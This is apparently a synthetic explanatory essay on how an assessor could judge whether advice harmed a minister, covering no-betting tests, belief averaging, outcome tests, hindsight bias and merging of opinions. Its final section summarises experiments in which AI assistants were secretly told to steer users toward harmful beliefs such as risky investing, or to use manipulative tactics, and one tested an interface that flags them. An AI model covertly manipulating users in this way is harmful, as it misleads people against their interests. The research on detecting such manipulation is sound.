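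Even an assessor who accepts these replies has to separate beliefs from stakes. Suppose the buyer is the minister whose prior is 0.1 but who chooses as if it were 0.4, because she values each unit gained on a good project at 4 and each unit lost on a bad one at 2/3. At a belief of 0.1, she would expect to gain 0.05 from the asset and the adviser would expect to gain 0.175. They agree about the project, and the trade reflects what success is worth to her, so the sale passes the test. Although the test needs no information about priors, it needs good information about payoffs, because a mistake about them can make a bet look like an ordinary exchange.

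### When nobody has a single probability

Some people cannot settle on one probability, a situation economists call ambiguity. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the original test is too narrow for such people. They extend it by letting the parties share a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and by valuing each option under the least favourable probability in the set.

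This can justify insurance that no single probability would support. Suppose the minister holds a claim that pays 1 if the project is good, and the adviser holds one that pays 1 if it is bad. They could exchange both claims for a certain 0.45 each, with the remaining 0.1 going on fees. They can't both gain at a single shared probability, because each claim would have to be worth less than 0.45, and the two are always worth 1 together. If they instead share a range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, each values their own claim at the lowest value in that range, 0.4, and gains 0.05 by giving it up.

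The extension still doesn't justify bets. An appendix to *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* proves that when everybody starts without risk, a shared set of probabilities can't justify any trade that a single shared probability couldn't. That result doesn't cover the sale of the asset, because the adviser starts with a risky holding, but the sale fails the test anyway. A low chance of success is the worst case for both the minister as a buyer and the adviser as an owner, so both would judge the sale by the lowest probability in their shared range. The minister gains only if that probability is above 1/3 and the adviser only if it is below, so they can't both gain.

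## Judging by an average of the two beliefs

The tests that don't specify a belief often produce no verdict. An assessor who must answer yes or no, perhaps because compensation depends on it, may prefer to combine the two priors into one compromise belief and use it to calculate the minister's gain. This calculation always produces an answer, though occasionally the result is that she broke even.

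With equal weights, the average of 0.4 and 0.1 is 0.25. At that belief, the report with x at 1/2 is worth 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125 to the minister, so it harmed her in expectation. If her prior has a weight of h and the adviser's has the rest, her gain is

0.10h − 0.35(1 − h) = 0.45h − 0.35

This is positive only if h is above 7/9, so the assessor would have to give her opinion more than three and a half times the weight of the adviser's to conclude that she gained. The belief-neutral criterion was inconclusive for this report because it allowed every value of h from 0 to 1. Averaging yields a verdict because the assessor has picked a single value, and the verdict is justified only to the extent that the assessor had a good reason for picking it.

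### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The 0.25 is an arithmetic average. To take a geometric average, the assessor multiplies the two probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one. For "good", the square root of 0.4 × 0.1 is 0.2. For "bad", the square root of 0.6 × 0.9 is about 0.735. The probability of "good" is therefore 0.2/0.935, or 0.214, which puts the minister's gain at about −0.18. The result is lower than 0.25 because this method gives more influence to whichever prior is closer to 0 or 1.

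| With x at 1/2 | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two priors, equal weights | 0.250 | 0.214 |
| Minister's gain at that belief | −0.125 | −0.179 |
| Weight on her prior at which she breaks even | 0.778 | 0.839 |
| Averaged prior, updated on a favourable report | 0.400 | 0.352 |
| Average of the two posteriors | 0.377 | 0.352 |

As the last two rows show, the result of arithmetic averaging depends on whether the assessor averages the priors and then applies Bayes' rule, or lets each party update and then averages the posteriors. With geometric averaging of the odds, the order doesn't matter, because the report doubles both parties' odds and so doubles their geometric average.

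The difference can decide a case. If x is 0.3, a favourable report raises the averaged prior of 0.25 to 0.526, so approval looks worthwhile. But the two posteriors, 0.690 and 0.270, average 0.480, so approval looks like a mistake. An assessor who averaged at both times would tell the minister beforehand to approve if the report was favourable and then, once a favourable report arrived, tell her to reject.

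Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, considers such reversals irrational in a group. A group that makes them cannot carry out its plans, and someone could sell it a series of bets that is certain to lose money. He proves that a group can avoid them only by averaging its members' beliefs geometrically and their values arithmetically. The proof assumes that the group's preferences change continuously with its members' preferences, and that they follow any unanimous preference when all members hold the same beliefs. The theorem excludes problems with only two states, where any news that rules something out settles the question. The minister's problem has three states once the report counts as part of the state, since a bad project can come with either kind of report.

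Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that the order of averaging and updating ought to matter. In his example, Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to there being no outbreak of a disease and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. After both learn that there is an outbreak, Alice is certain that it is mild and Bob is still certain that it is severe. Someone who sees only these posteriors and trusts Alice and Bob equally will think mild and severe equally likely. Someone who saw the priors knows that Alice had thought any outbreak unlikely, and so has reason to trust her less. Averaging the priors and then updating gives her less weight, and the probability of a mild outbreak is only 1/11.

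The same adjustment explains the minister's figure of 0.4. She had given a favourable report a probability of 0.70 and the adviser had given it 0.55, so updating the averaged prior is the same as averaging the posteriors with a weight of 0.56 on hers and 0.44 on the adviser's. Since the gain from advice uses beliefs from before the report, an assessor who averages arithmetically should average the priors. If the file contains only the posteriors, the assessor can use x to recover the priors.

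Geometric averaging has a different weakness, because its result depends on how the states are divided. Suppose the parties divide failure into cost overruns and weak demand. The minister gives these probabilities of 0.55 and 0.05, and the adviser 0.05 and 0.85. Neither has changed their mind about the chance of success, so its arithmetic average is still 0.25. But its geometric average rises from 0.214 to 0.350, because the two disagree sharply about how the project would fail. The minister's gain goes from −0.18 to +0.02, so an assessor could reverse the verdict by rewriting the list of states. Dietrich accepts that arithmetic averaging avoids this problem, but he points out that people who start to consider new scenarios often revise their old probabilities.

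The geometric average can even contradict a probability both parties agree on. Suppose both put success at 0.3, but one gives two kinds of failure probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.6. The geometric average then puts success at 0.38. A planner using it would pay 0.35 for an asset worth 1 on success, though both parties would refuse. Yang shows that this kind of conflict is hard to avoid, because a rule must always follow a single expert if it follows the experts' unanimous advice, rates an option's prospects higher when they all become more hopeful about it, and gives the same answer before and after updating.

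### Why no average respects every shared preference

An assessor might defend an average as fair to both parties, but it can favour one option when another would suit both better. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) show this in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, for a group that forms its belief only from its members' beliefs and its values only from its members' values. If such a group adopts any belief that all its members share, and never chooses an option when another would suit them all better, its belief must always be that of one particular member.

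Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, obtained a similar result for people who satisfy Savage's axioms. Under a weak requirement to respect unanimity, and some technical restrictions, the group's ranking has to follow one person's. Under a stronger requirement, no group ranking is possible. Mongin later noted that the second result has exceptions when the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities, and that relaxing the technical restrictions makes other group rankings possible.

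A short calculation shows why one person has to prevail. Let Δ_M(θ) and Δ_A(θ) be the changes that a proposal makes to the minister's and the adviser's payoffs in state θ. A planner who holds belief r, and gives their payoffs weights w_M and w_A, values the proposal at

Σ r(θ) [w_M Δ_M(θ) + w_A Δ_A(θ)]

Suppose proposals can change either person's payoff by any amount in any state. A planner who must favour whatever both people favour then has to value each proposal at a weighted sum of what the two expect from it themselves:

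α Σ p_M(θ) Δ_M(θ) + β Σ p_A(θ) Δ_A(θ)

Here p_M and p_A are their priors, and α and β are fixed numbers. The two expressions match for every proposal only if r(θ)w_M = αp_M(θ) and r(θ)w_A = βp_A(θ) in every state. The planner's belief must therefore equal the prior of anyone whose payoff has any weight. Since the minister and the adviser have different priors, one of their payoffs must have no weight.

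In the earlier bet, the adviser pays the minister 2 if the project is good, and she pays the adviser 1 if it is bad. If each must also pay a fee of 0.05, then by their own priors the minister expects to gain 0.15 and the adviser 0.65, so both want the bet. A planner who believes the project has a 0.25 probability of being good and counts their payoffs equally must refuse it, because the payments between them cancel out and the fees leave a certain total loss of 0.10.

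### Spurious unanimity

Many economists think the planner would be right to refuse. The two parties agree on the bet only because they disagree about the project. In a 1997 working paper, Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, which arises when people's differences over facts and their differences over values cancel out. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give an example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), in which two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0. Each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win, so each expects to gain at least 0.1 by fighting. But their payoffs add up to −4 whoever wins, and if they held similar beliefs, at least one would back down.

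People can also agree on a probability for contradictory reasons. In one of Dietrich's examples, everyone opposes Brexit because they are convinced it will harm the British economy. Some think the government's advisers predicted harm and told the truth, while others think the advisers denied any harm and were mistaken. Dietrich therefore asks planners to respect unanimity only when people share all their beliefs.

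The minister's report is a less clear case. Both parties want it, yet she loses 0.125 at the averaged belief of 0.25. The report passes the no-betting test, so their agreement isn't spurious in the way the duellists' is. The conflict arises because the assessor counts only her payoff. If both payoffs count equally, the pair gains 0.5 at the same belief.

The impossibility theorems are about choosing on behalf of two people, but someone assessing harm is estimating what happened to one. The theorems therefore don't rule out judging the minister by an average of the two beliefs, though they do undermine the claim that the average is neutral because it respects what both parties want.

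### What each way out gives up

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that averaging can work if a planner must respect unanimity only about options whose possible outcomes have probabilities on which everyone agrees. If all members of a group give an event a probability of 1/2, they are indifferent between betting on it and betting against it. The planner must then be indifferent too, and so must also give it 1/2. From this condition they prove that the planner's belief must be a linear combination of the members' beliefs, with weights that add up to one, and that the planner's utility must be a linear combination of the members' utilities.

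The drawback is that a shared preference doesn't count when it depends on a disputed probability, as in the minister's case. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Without a further condition they can even be negative, so 0.5 counts as a combination of 0.4 and 0.1, with weights of 4/3 and −1/3.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, determines the weights by requiring the planner to be consistent across groups with different preferences. Under his six conditions, the planner must give everyone's belief the same weight, rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and add them up. The weights are equal because one condition requires the planner to treat people symmetrically, regardless of how well they forecast. Without that condition, the others allow any fixed positive weights. Brandl's proof needs at least three people, and he leaves open whether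 the result holds for two, so it doesn't cover the minister and her adviser.

Brandl's average leaves out anyone who is indifferent between all the options, because beliefs in the model come from preferences and a person with no preferences reveals no belief. An expert with no stake in the project would therefore have no weight, while a consultant on a success fee would have as much weight as the minister. This may suit a theory of how to serve everyone's interests, but it is a strange way to estimate the project's chances.

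A planner can also hold a set of beliefs and leave some options unranked. According to a 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues, which Kurata and Nakamura restate, such a planner can respect every unanimous preference and still give everybody some weight, as long as everybody finds at least one of the same beliefs plausible. Suppose the minister finds any probability from 0.3 to 0.5 plausible, and the adviser any from 0.1 to 0.35. The planner can then use the overlap, from 0.3 to 0.35. With x at 1/2, the minister's gain over that range runs from −0.05 to +0.025, so the planner reaches no verdict, whereas the main attraction of averaging was that it guaranteed one. If the parties hold exactly 0.4 and 0.1, their beliefs don't overlap and the planner must ignore one of them.

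An overlap is not enough if people find some beliefs more plausible than others. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* models this by letting a person accept a change that does somewhat worse under a belief she finds less plausible. The paper proves that the planner must still ignore somebody unless everyone shares a most plausible belief. If the single most plausible figure was 0.34 to a minister and 0.33 to an adviser, they would fail this condition, however much their other beliefs overlapped.

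Kurata and Nakamura ask whether a planner should also respect people's reluctance to judge. In one example, Ann and Bob both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for a certain state. Under a reform, Ann would gain 30 in that state and lose 70 otherwise, while Bob would lose 70 in that state and gain 30 otherwise. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good, because Ann's expected gain from the reform is 10 if the probability is 0.8, and Bob's is 10 if it is 0.2. But together they would lose 40 in either case, so a planner who counts them equally should prefer the status quo. Their unanimous reluctance is spurious even though they have the same set of beliefs, and a planner who always respected such unanimity would have to ignore one person's payoffs.

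They reach a more useful result with a condition that resembles the good-faith test. The planner must accept any change that leaves each person at least as well off in expectation under every individual's beliefs. If there are also two outcomes that everybody ranks in the same order, every belief the planner uses must be a weighted average of the individuals' beliefs. This is probably the best argument for averaging, because it relies only on agreements that would hold if people exchanged beliefs. But it doesn't determine the weights, and the minister's verdict depends on them.

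### What entitles the adviser to any weight

In a joint decision, everyone the outcome affects has a claim to be heard. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler worry that if nobody could combine people's preferences, a ruling party might feel free to disregard minorities. That is a reason to count the adviser's payoff when deciding for both parties, but not to let the adviser's opinion alter an estimate of how much the minister gained. A belief should affect that estimate only if it is informative about the project, and a fee for approval doesn't make the adviser better informed.

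With equal weights, the minister's result still depends on who advised her. It is −0.125 if the adviser's prior is 0.1 and +0.325 if it is 0.7, a difference half as large as when judging by the sender's prior alone. The result also depends on how many people are included in the average. If three of the adviser's colleagues also have a prior of 0.1, including them lowers the equal average from 0.25 to 0.16, even if they know nothing that the adviser doesn't.

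Advisers who expect an assessor to average can also misstate their beliefs. In an arithmetic average with equal weights and x at 1/2, an adviser who claims any prior above 0.267 makes the minister appear to have gained. Geometric averaging is easier to exploit, because an adviser who claims to be certain of success pulls the average to 1.

Past forecasts can supply a better reason for the weights. If the assessor thinks that one of the two parties has the right probabilities but doesn't know which, each party's weight is the chance that its probabilities are the right ones, and the arithmetic average follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The assessor can then use Bayes' rule to revise the weights, multiplying each one by the probability that the party gave to what happened. This adjustment lowered Alice's credibility after the outbreak.

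Suppose the two parties had earlier forecast ten similar, independent projects, with the minister always giving 0.4 and the adviser always giving 0.1, and the assessor started with equal weights. If two of the ten succeeded, the minister's weight falls to 0.38. A third success would raise it to 0.79, just above the 7/9 she needs, and reverse the verdict by making her gain +0.005. An assessor who can't settle on exact weights might follow a cautious rule that Yang describes and use the least favourable weights in a plausible range. If the minister's weight could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, the rule gives a gain of −0.125, the same as equal weights.

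These weights are reliable only if the parties made their forecasts before the results came in, on comparable projects, and without using them to sell anything. An assessor with a record that good may not need an average. Three successes in ten suggest a probability of about 0.3, at which the minister loses 0.05, whereas the weighted average of the two priors is 0.337. The average is higher because the weights are calculated as if the true probability must be either 0.4 or 0.1, although the record fits a number between them better than either one.

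## Checking the judgement against outcomes

With enough results from comparable projects, an assessor can estimate the chance of success directly, without having to choose between the minister's prior and the adviser's. A single result is not enough, although people often judge advice that way.

### What one failure shows

Suppose the minister approved the project after a favourable report and it failed. The advice actually harmed her, whatever anybody believed beforehand, but it may still have benefited her in expectation. If 40 percent of such projects succeed and x is 1/2, three in seven of those she approves will fail, yet the advice is worth +0.10 to her on average. If only 10 percent succeed, with the same x, two in eleven of those she approves will still succeed, and in those cases she will have benefited from advice that harmed her in expectation.

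A failure is weak evidence about the odds of success. If an assessor initially thought the minister's estimate of 0.4 and the adviser's estimate of 0.1 were equally likely to be right, a failure would raise the probability that the adviser was right only from 50 to 60 percent. A success would raise the probability that the minister was right from 50 to 80 percent.

According to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), outcomes directly measure the quality of a decision only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the objective probabilities. The minister lacked that information, since she and the adviser had read the same files and still disagreed.

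People give single outcomes much more weight than this. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) recruited 692 online participants to repeat a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Some learned that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed, and they all rated the decision to operate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure when the physician had made the decision, and 1.76 and 0.90 when the patient had made it.

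Most of these participants may not have seen this as a mistake. Asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they gave average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the outcome also affected the ratings of people who said it should not count. And the participants already knew the risk of death, so they could learn almost nothing more about it from one failed operation.

### How hindsight changes the estimate

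An assessor who knows that the project failed may also overestimate how foreseeable the failure was. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) attributes this bias to people not realising how much an event has changed their view of the world. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

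Attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's founding experiment, published in 1975, have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all its comparisons.

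The size and even the direction of the effect may depend on the question asked. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as 12.6 points less foreseeable after learning the outcome than before, the opposite of hindsight bias. But their memories of their expectations shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome. A shift of seven percentage points would take the minister's remembered 0.4 just below the break-even belief.

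Telling people to ignore what they know may not be enough. Two weeks after the main study, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* asked participants to judge events as if they did not know the outcome. Participants whose last judgement in the main study was made in hindsight gave the true outcome a probability of 63 percent, compared with 54 percent for those whose last judgement was made in foresight. It seems safer to give the file, with the outcome removed, to reviewers who have never heard how the project ended.

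### A test for repeated advice

Now suppose the adviser has reported on many similar projects. With even stakes, the minister should approve a project only if success is at least as likely as failure. An assessor can therefore compare the success rate of the projects she approved on the advice with one half. Call that rate s. Each approval brings her s − (1 − s) on average, and without the advice she would have rejected every project for a payoff of 0, so her gain per report is

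G = P(approve) × (2s − 1)

This is negative exactly when s is below one half. The calculation doesn't use x or anyone's prior, so the test works even if the adviser lied about the report's reliability.

With x at 1/2, s is 0.4/0.7, or 57 percent, if the true base rate is 0.4, and 0.1/0.55, or 18 percent, if the base rate is 0.1. These rates are far apart, but chance can hide the difference in a short record. Suppose the assessor looks at 20 approvals and signals harm if five or fewer succeeded. If the true success rate were exactly one half, all 2²⁰ sequences of successes and failures would be equally likely, and 21,700 of them contain five or fewer successes. The assessor would then wrongly signal harm about 2 percent of the time.

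| True base rate | Success rate among approvals | Gain per report | Chance of five or fewer successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | −0.35 | 86% |
| 0.2 | 33% | −0.20 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 46% | −0.05 | 4% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 0 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 57% | +0.10 | 0.4% |

So twenty approvals are enough to detect very bad advice, but usually not moderately harmful advice. The assessor would need roughly 1,650 approvals to detect the 46 percent rate as reliably as the 18 percent rate.

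Six or more successes in 20 do not show that the advice was good. An assessor might declare a benefit only after 15 or more, which is as unlikely as five or fewer when the true success rate is one half. Advice worth +0.10 would reach that cut-off only 8 percent of the time. Most records of this length will fall between the two cut-offs and will not support a verdict either way.

The 2 percent error rate also assumes that the assessor chose the adviser before seeing the results. If an inspectorate tested 50 advisers who all broke even, it would have about a 65 percent chance of accusing at least one of them. The same problem arises when a run of failures prompts the inquiry. The assessor should then leave out those failures and test the adviser's other approvals, or wait for new ones.

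### What can spoil the test

The calculation treats each approval as a separate draw from the same kind of project. Twenty projects that all depended on the same economic boom are closer to one observation than to twenty. Counting too early can also mislead. If bad projects collapse within a year and good ones take five years to succeed, a count after two years will make good advice look harmful.

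The assessor should count only approvals that the advice caused. Suppose ten of the 20 projects were strong and nine succeeded, while ten were weak and three succeeded. The overall success rate is 60 percent, and the minister's net result is 12 − 8 = +4. But if she would have approved the strong projects anyway, the advice changed only her decisions about the weak ones, and their net result is 3 − 7 = −4.

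Averages cause a related problem in the research this kind of test comes from. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces the "outcome test" to Becker, who proposed looking for discrimination in the success rates of decisions rather than in approval rates. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, for example, the lender may have held them to a higher standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, point out that repayment rates can differ even if the lender treats everybody alike, because one group may include more very safe borrowers. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that this can produce misleading results in practice. So if projects approved on one adviser's reports succeed more often than those approved on another's, the first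 adviser may have had better projects to report on. Comparing each adviser's success rate with one half avoids this problem, because that benchmark comes from the minister's payoffs.

The benchmark changes if gains and losses differ in size. If she loses three times as much from a failure as she gains from a success, she needs a success rate of 75 percent to break even. When the stakes differ from case to case, the assessor should add up payoffs instead of counting successes. For example, seven successes that gain 1 each and three failures that lose 3 each give a success rate of 70 percent but a net loss of 2.

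Nobody finds out how a rejected project would have turned out. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed another crime or failed to appear in court. In the running case, this doesn't affect a comparison with silence, because the minister would have rejected those projects without advice. But an assessor who assumes that the 57 percent success rate of approved projects applies to all projects will overestimate the overall rate, since the report has already filtered out some of the bad ones. If x is known, the assessor can multiply the approved projects' odds of success, 4:3, by x to recover the original odds of 2:3.

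Missing outcomes are a bigger problem when an adviser talks somebody out of acting. Suppose another minister normally approves projects, and an adviser persuades her to reject 20. If each rejection counts as −1 when the project was good and +1 when it was bad, the total effect could be anywhere from −20 to +20. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person may approve what another refuses. If a neighbouring ministry later built eight of the 20 and six succeeded, those eight rejections add up to −4. The range for all 20 then narrows to between −16 and +8, provided the projects would have gone equally well under her.

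To extend the result from those eight projects to the other 12, we have to assume that the neighbour did not pick the best ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the same problem when a judge has seen things that the records leave out. Without further assumptions, it obtains only partial answers. To get a single answer, it has to assume, roughly, that the recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case had some chance of approval.

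Advice can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies published predictions that change the population they describe, when outcomes are visible only for accepted cases. A favourable report might attract investors who rescue weak projects. The minister would then benefit from the advice, but the projects' success wouldn't show that the report was accurate.

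The test gives the wrong answer if the advice changes what she would have had without it. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) emphasises that we observe outcomes under only one of the possible decisions. Suppose news of each study leads a partner to abandon a smaller scheme that would have been worth 0.2 to the minister. With a base rate of 0.4 and x at 1/2, 57 percent of her approvals still succeed, but she ends up with 0.10 per project when she would have had 0.20 without the advice.

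An adviser may also behave well until the stakes are high. Twenty successes in 20 small projects would normally justify 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is above 86 percent. If the adviser then recommends a project 50 times as large and it fails, the minister's total is 20 − 50 = −30, even though 20 of the 21 projects succeeded. The small projects were not comparable to the large one because the adviser had much less to gain by misleading her. An assessor should look for past cases in which the adviser's reward was as large as in the disputed one, and treat the good record as weak evidence if there are none.

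### Whether shared evidence brings the two together

If the minister and the adviser kept watching the same results, they might come to agree, which would give the assessor a single belief to use. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about this in 1962. Suppose two people start with different priors about a sequence of observations, and neither rules out anything the other considers possible. As they watch the sequence together, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero, and both are certain in advance that it will.

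QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the proof, which uses the ratio of the probabilities that the two people had assigned to everything observed so far. Under the probabilities of the person in the denominator, the ratio's expected next value is always its current value, and a positive quantity with that property must settle at a finite limit. Under the other person's probabilities, the condition on the priors keeps that limit above zero. New observations change the ratio only when the two people forecast them differently, so once the ratio has settled, their forecasts must be almost the same.

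*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that this condition, called absolute continuity, is essentially necessary for opinions to merge. It can fail in ordinary-looking cases. Suppose the minister is certain that each project independently has a 0.4 chance of success, and the adviser is certain that the chance is 0.1. Each has ruled out the long-run success rate that the other expects, so no number of results will change either person's mind. In QuantEcon's example, one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time and another is certain of 75 percent, so they stay 45 percentage points apart however many flips they see.

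An assessor therefore has to ask how firmly each party holds their estimate. Suppose the minister's 0.4 is an average over many possible success rates, and she holds it as firmly as if she had seen four successes in ten projects. The adviser holds 0.1 as firmly as if one project in ten had succeeded. If they then watch 20 comparable projects and four succeed, the minister's estimate falls to 8/30, or 0.27, and the adviser's rises to 5/30, or 0.17. Both estimates are now below 1/3, so they can agree that approving a project of this kind on a report with x at 1/2 was a bad bet, though the minister could not have known it when she approved.

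A single failure would have moved her only to 0.36 and the adviser to 0.09. The theorem concerns what happens after unlimited shared evidence, but a minister who has approved one irreversible project gets only one result, and it comes too late to change her decision.

Merging can also be slow. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who first expects 11 percent heads and an optimist who expects 89 percent. After 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time, the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. But their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) stresses that the theorem covers every future event at once, which is far more agreement than an assessor needs to judge one more project.

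Even people who come to agree on what they will observe may disagree about what it means. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that a very small doubt about the reliability of signals can leave people with very different beliefs after unlimited evidence. In one of the paper's examples, inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country suspect a secret weapons programme, but they would suspect their instruments if they found it everywhere.

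Suppose the minister and the adviser see thousands of reports, 70 percent of them favourable, but never learn how any project turned out. The minister's base rate of 0.4 and x of 1/2 explain that figure as well as the adviser's base rate of 0.1 and x of 2/3. They will agree on how likely the next report is to be favourable, but the minister will value the advice at +0.10 and the adviser at −0.50. They could distinguish the two explanations only by learning the projects' results or by testing the report on projects of known quality.

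### Substitutes when the decision happens once

An assessor with one disputed project can estimate its chance of success from a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough for their success rate to serve as an estimate. If two of 20 comparable projects succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 32 percent. Its upper end is just below the break-even belief, so the assessor can find that the report with x at 1/2 harmed the minister in expectation. If one of 10 succeeded, the observed rate is the same, but the interval extends to 45 percent, which is above the break-even belief, so the assessor can't make that finding.

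These intervals allow for chance but not for a badly chosen class. Suppose the same contractor had built 12 of the ministry's earlier projects and five had succeeded. Those 12 resemble the disputed project more closely, but the interval for their success rate runs from 15 to 72 percent, which is too wide for a verdict. Each party will prefer the class that supports their case, so someone who doesn't know how the disputed project ended should choose the class.

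The assessor could also ask several forecasters to estimate the project's chances from the original file. They should have no stake in the answer, not know the outcome and not see each other's estimates. An AI system could be one of them if it has a good record on similar questions and its training data end before the result became public. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the errors are unrelated, the error of a five-forecast average has a standard deviation of 0.067. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because everyone relied on the same consultant's summary, that figure is 0.116, and adding more forecasters cannot bring it below 0.106. An average forecast of 0.25 is only 0.08 below the break-even belief, so even five independent forecasters would leave real doubt about the verdict.

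Forecasts that the minister and the adviser recorded in advance on other projects can show whose judgement deserves more trust. Suppose the minister always gives a project a 0.4 chance of success and the adviser always gives it 0.1. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the minister scores better by 0.45 on each success, and the adviser scores better by 0.15 on each failure. The adviser therefore scores better overall whenever fewer than a quarter of the projects succeed.

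| | Wrong party scores better after 10 projects | After 30 projects |
|---|---|---|
| True rate is 0.1 | 7% | 0.8% |
| True rate is 0.4 | 17% | 4% |

Scoring needs less data than the outcome test because it only determines which of two given forecasts is closer to the truth. It works best if both parties forecast every project, including those the minister expects to reject, and if somebody builds enough of the rejected ones to show how they turn out. Otherwise the score measures only how well the parties judge projects that already looked promising.

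## What experiments with AI advisers can and cannot show about harm

An assessor reviewing one project has to work out what the minister would have done without the advice. In an experiment, researchers can observe what people do without advice by randomly choosing who receives it. Several large experiments in 2026 leave little doubt that AI advisers can change people's beliefs and some of their decisions. To show harm, researchers also need to know what the participants believed beforehand, what they stood to gain or lose, and what the advice replaced.

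### How far AI advisers move beliefs

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated. Elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

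Most of this advantage seems to have come from how much information the AI systems could supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human typing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants who received a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied to them (a correlation of 0.05), so an assessor has to check the claims rather than rely on the receiver's impression of an adviser's honesty.

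Other experiments gave the AI system a hidden aim. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* by Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some talked to an ordinary assistant. The others talked to one that the researchers had secretly told to steer them towards either something harmful, such as risky investments, or something meant to be good for them. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 and reported their confidence in the rating. The ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction, and a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds of a shift towards the harmful belief.

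Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a way of protecting people from such an assistant. All 488 participants talked to one with a harmful hidden aim, but 238 used an interface that labelled its manipulative tactics and explained what it might be trying to achieve. Their ratings moved 3.3 points towards the assistant's aim, compared with 15.3 points for the others. Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups. The 12-point difference in ratings measures how much the interface helped, but it doesn't show how much the assistant changed people's beliefs, because nobody in the study talked to an honest one.

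None of these figures measures harm. Suppose an AI adviser raised the minister's probability by 15.3 points, from 0.4 to 0.553, so that she approved the project. An honest report with a false-favourable rate of 0.54 would justify that rise, and by her own prior it would give her an expected gain of 0.08. If the adviser instead used flattery, which works equally well whether the project is good or bad, she would approve every project, for an expected loss of 0.2. Both cases would produce the same before-and-after ratings. If she had started at 0.2 or 0.6, a rise of 15.3 points would not have changed her decision.

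The statements that participants rated also make it hard to say who was right. Shen and colleagues, for example, asked participants to rate the statement that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. No later event could show that someone should have rated this 37 rather than 53. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may interpret such statements differently, and suggest that future work could measure behaviour, such as what people are willing to pay.

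### Experiments with money at stake

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements. They gave the model a side to argue for, and told one version to use manipulative tactics and another not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group read cards that were also slanted towards one side.

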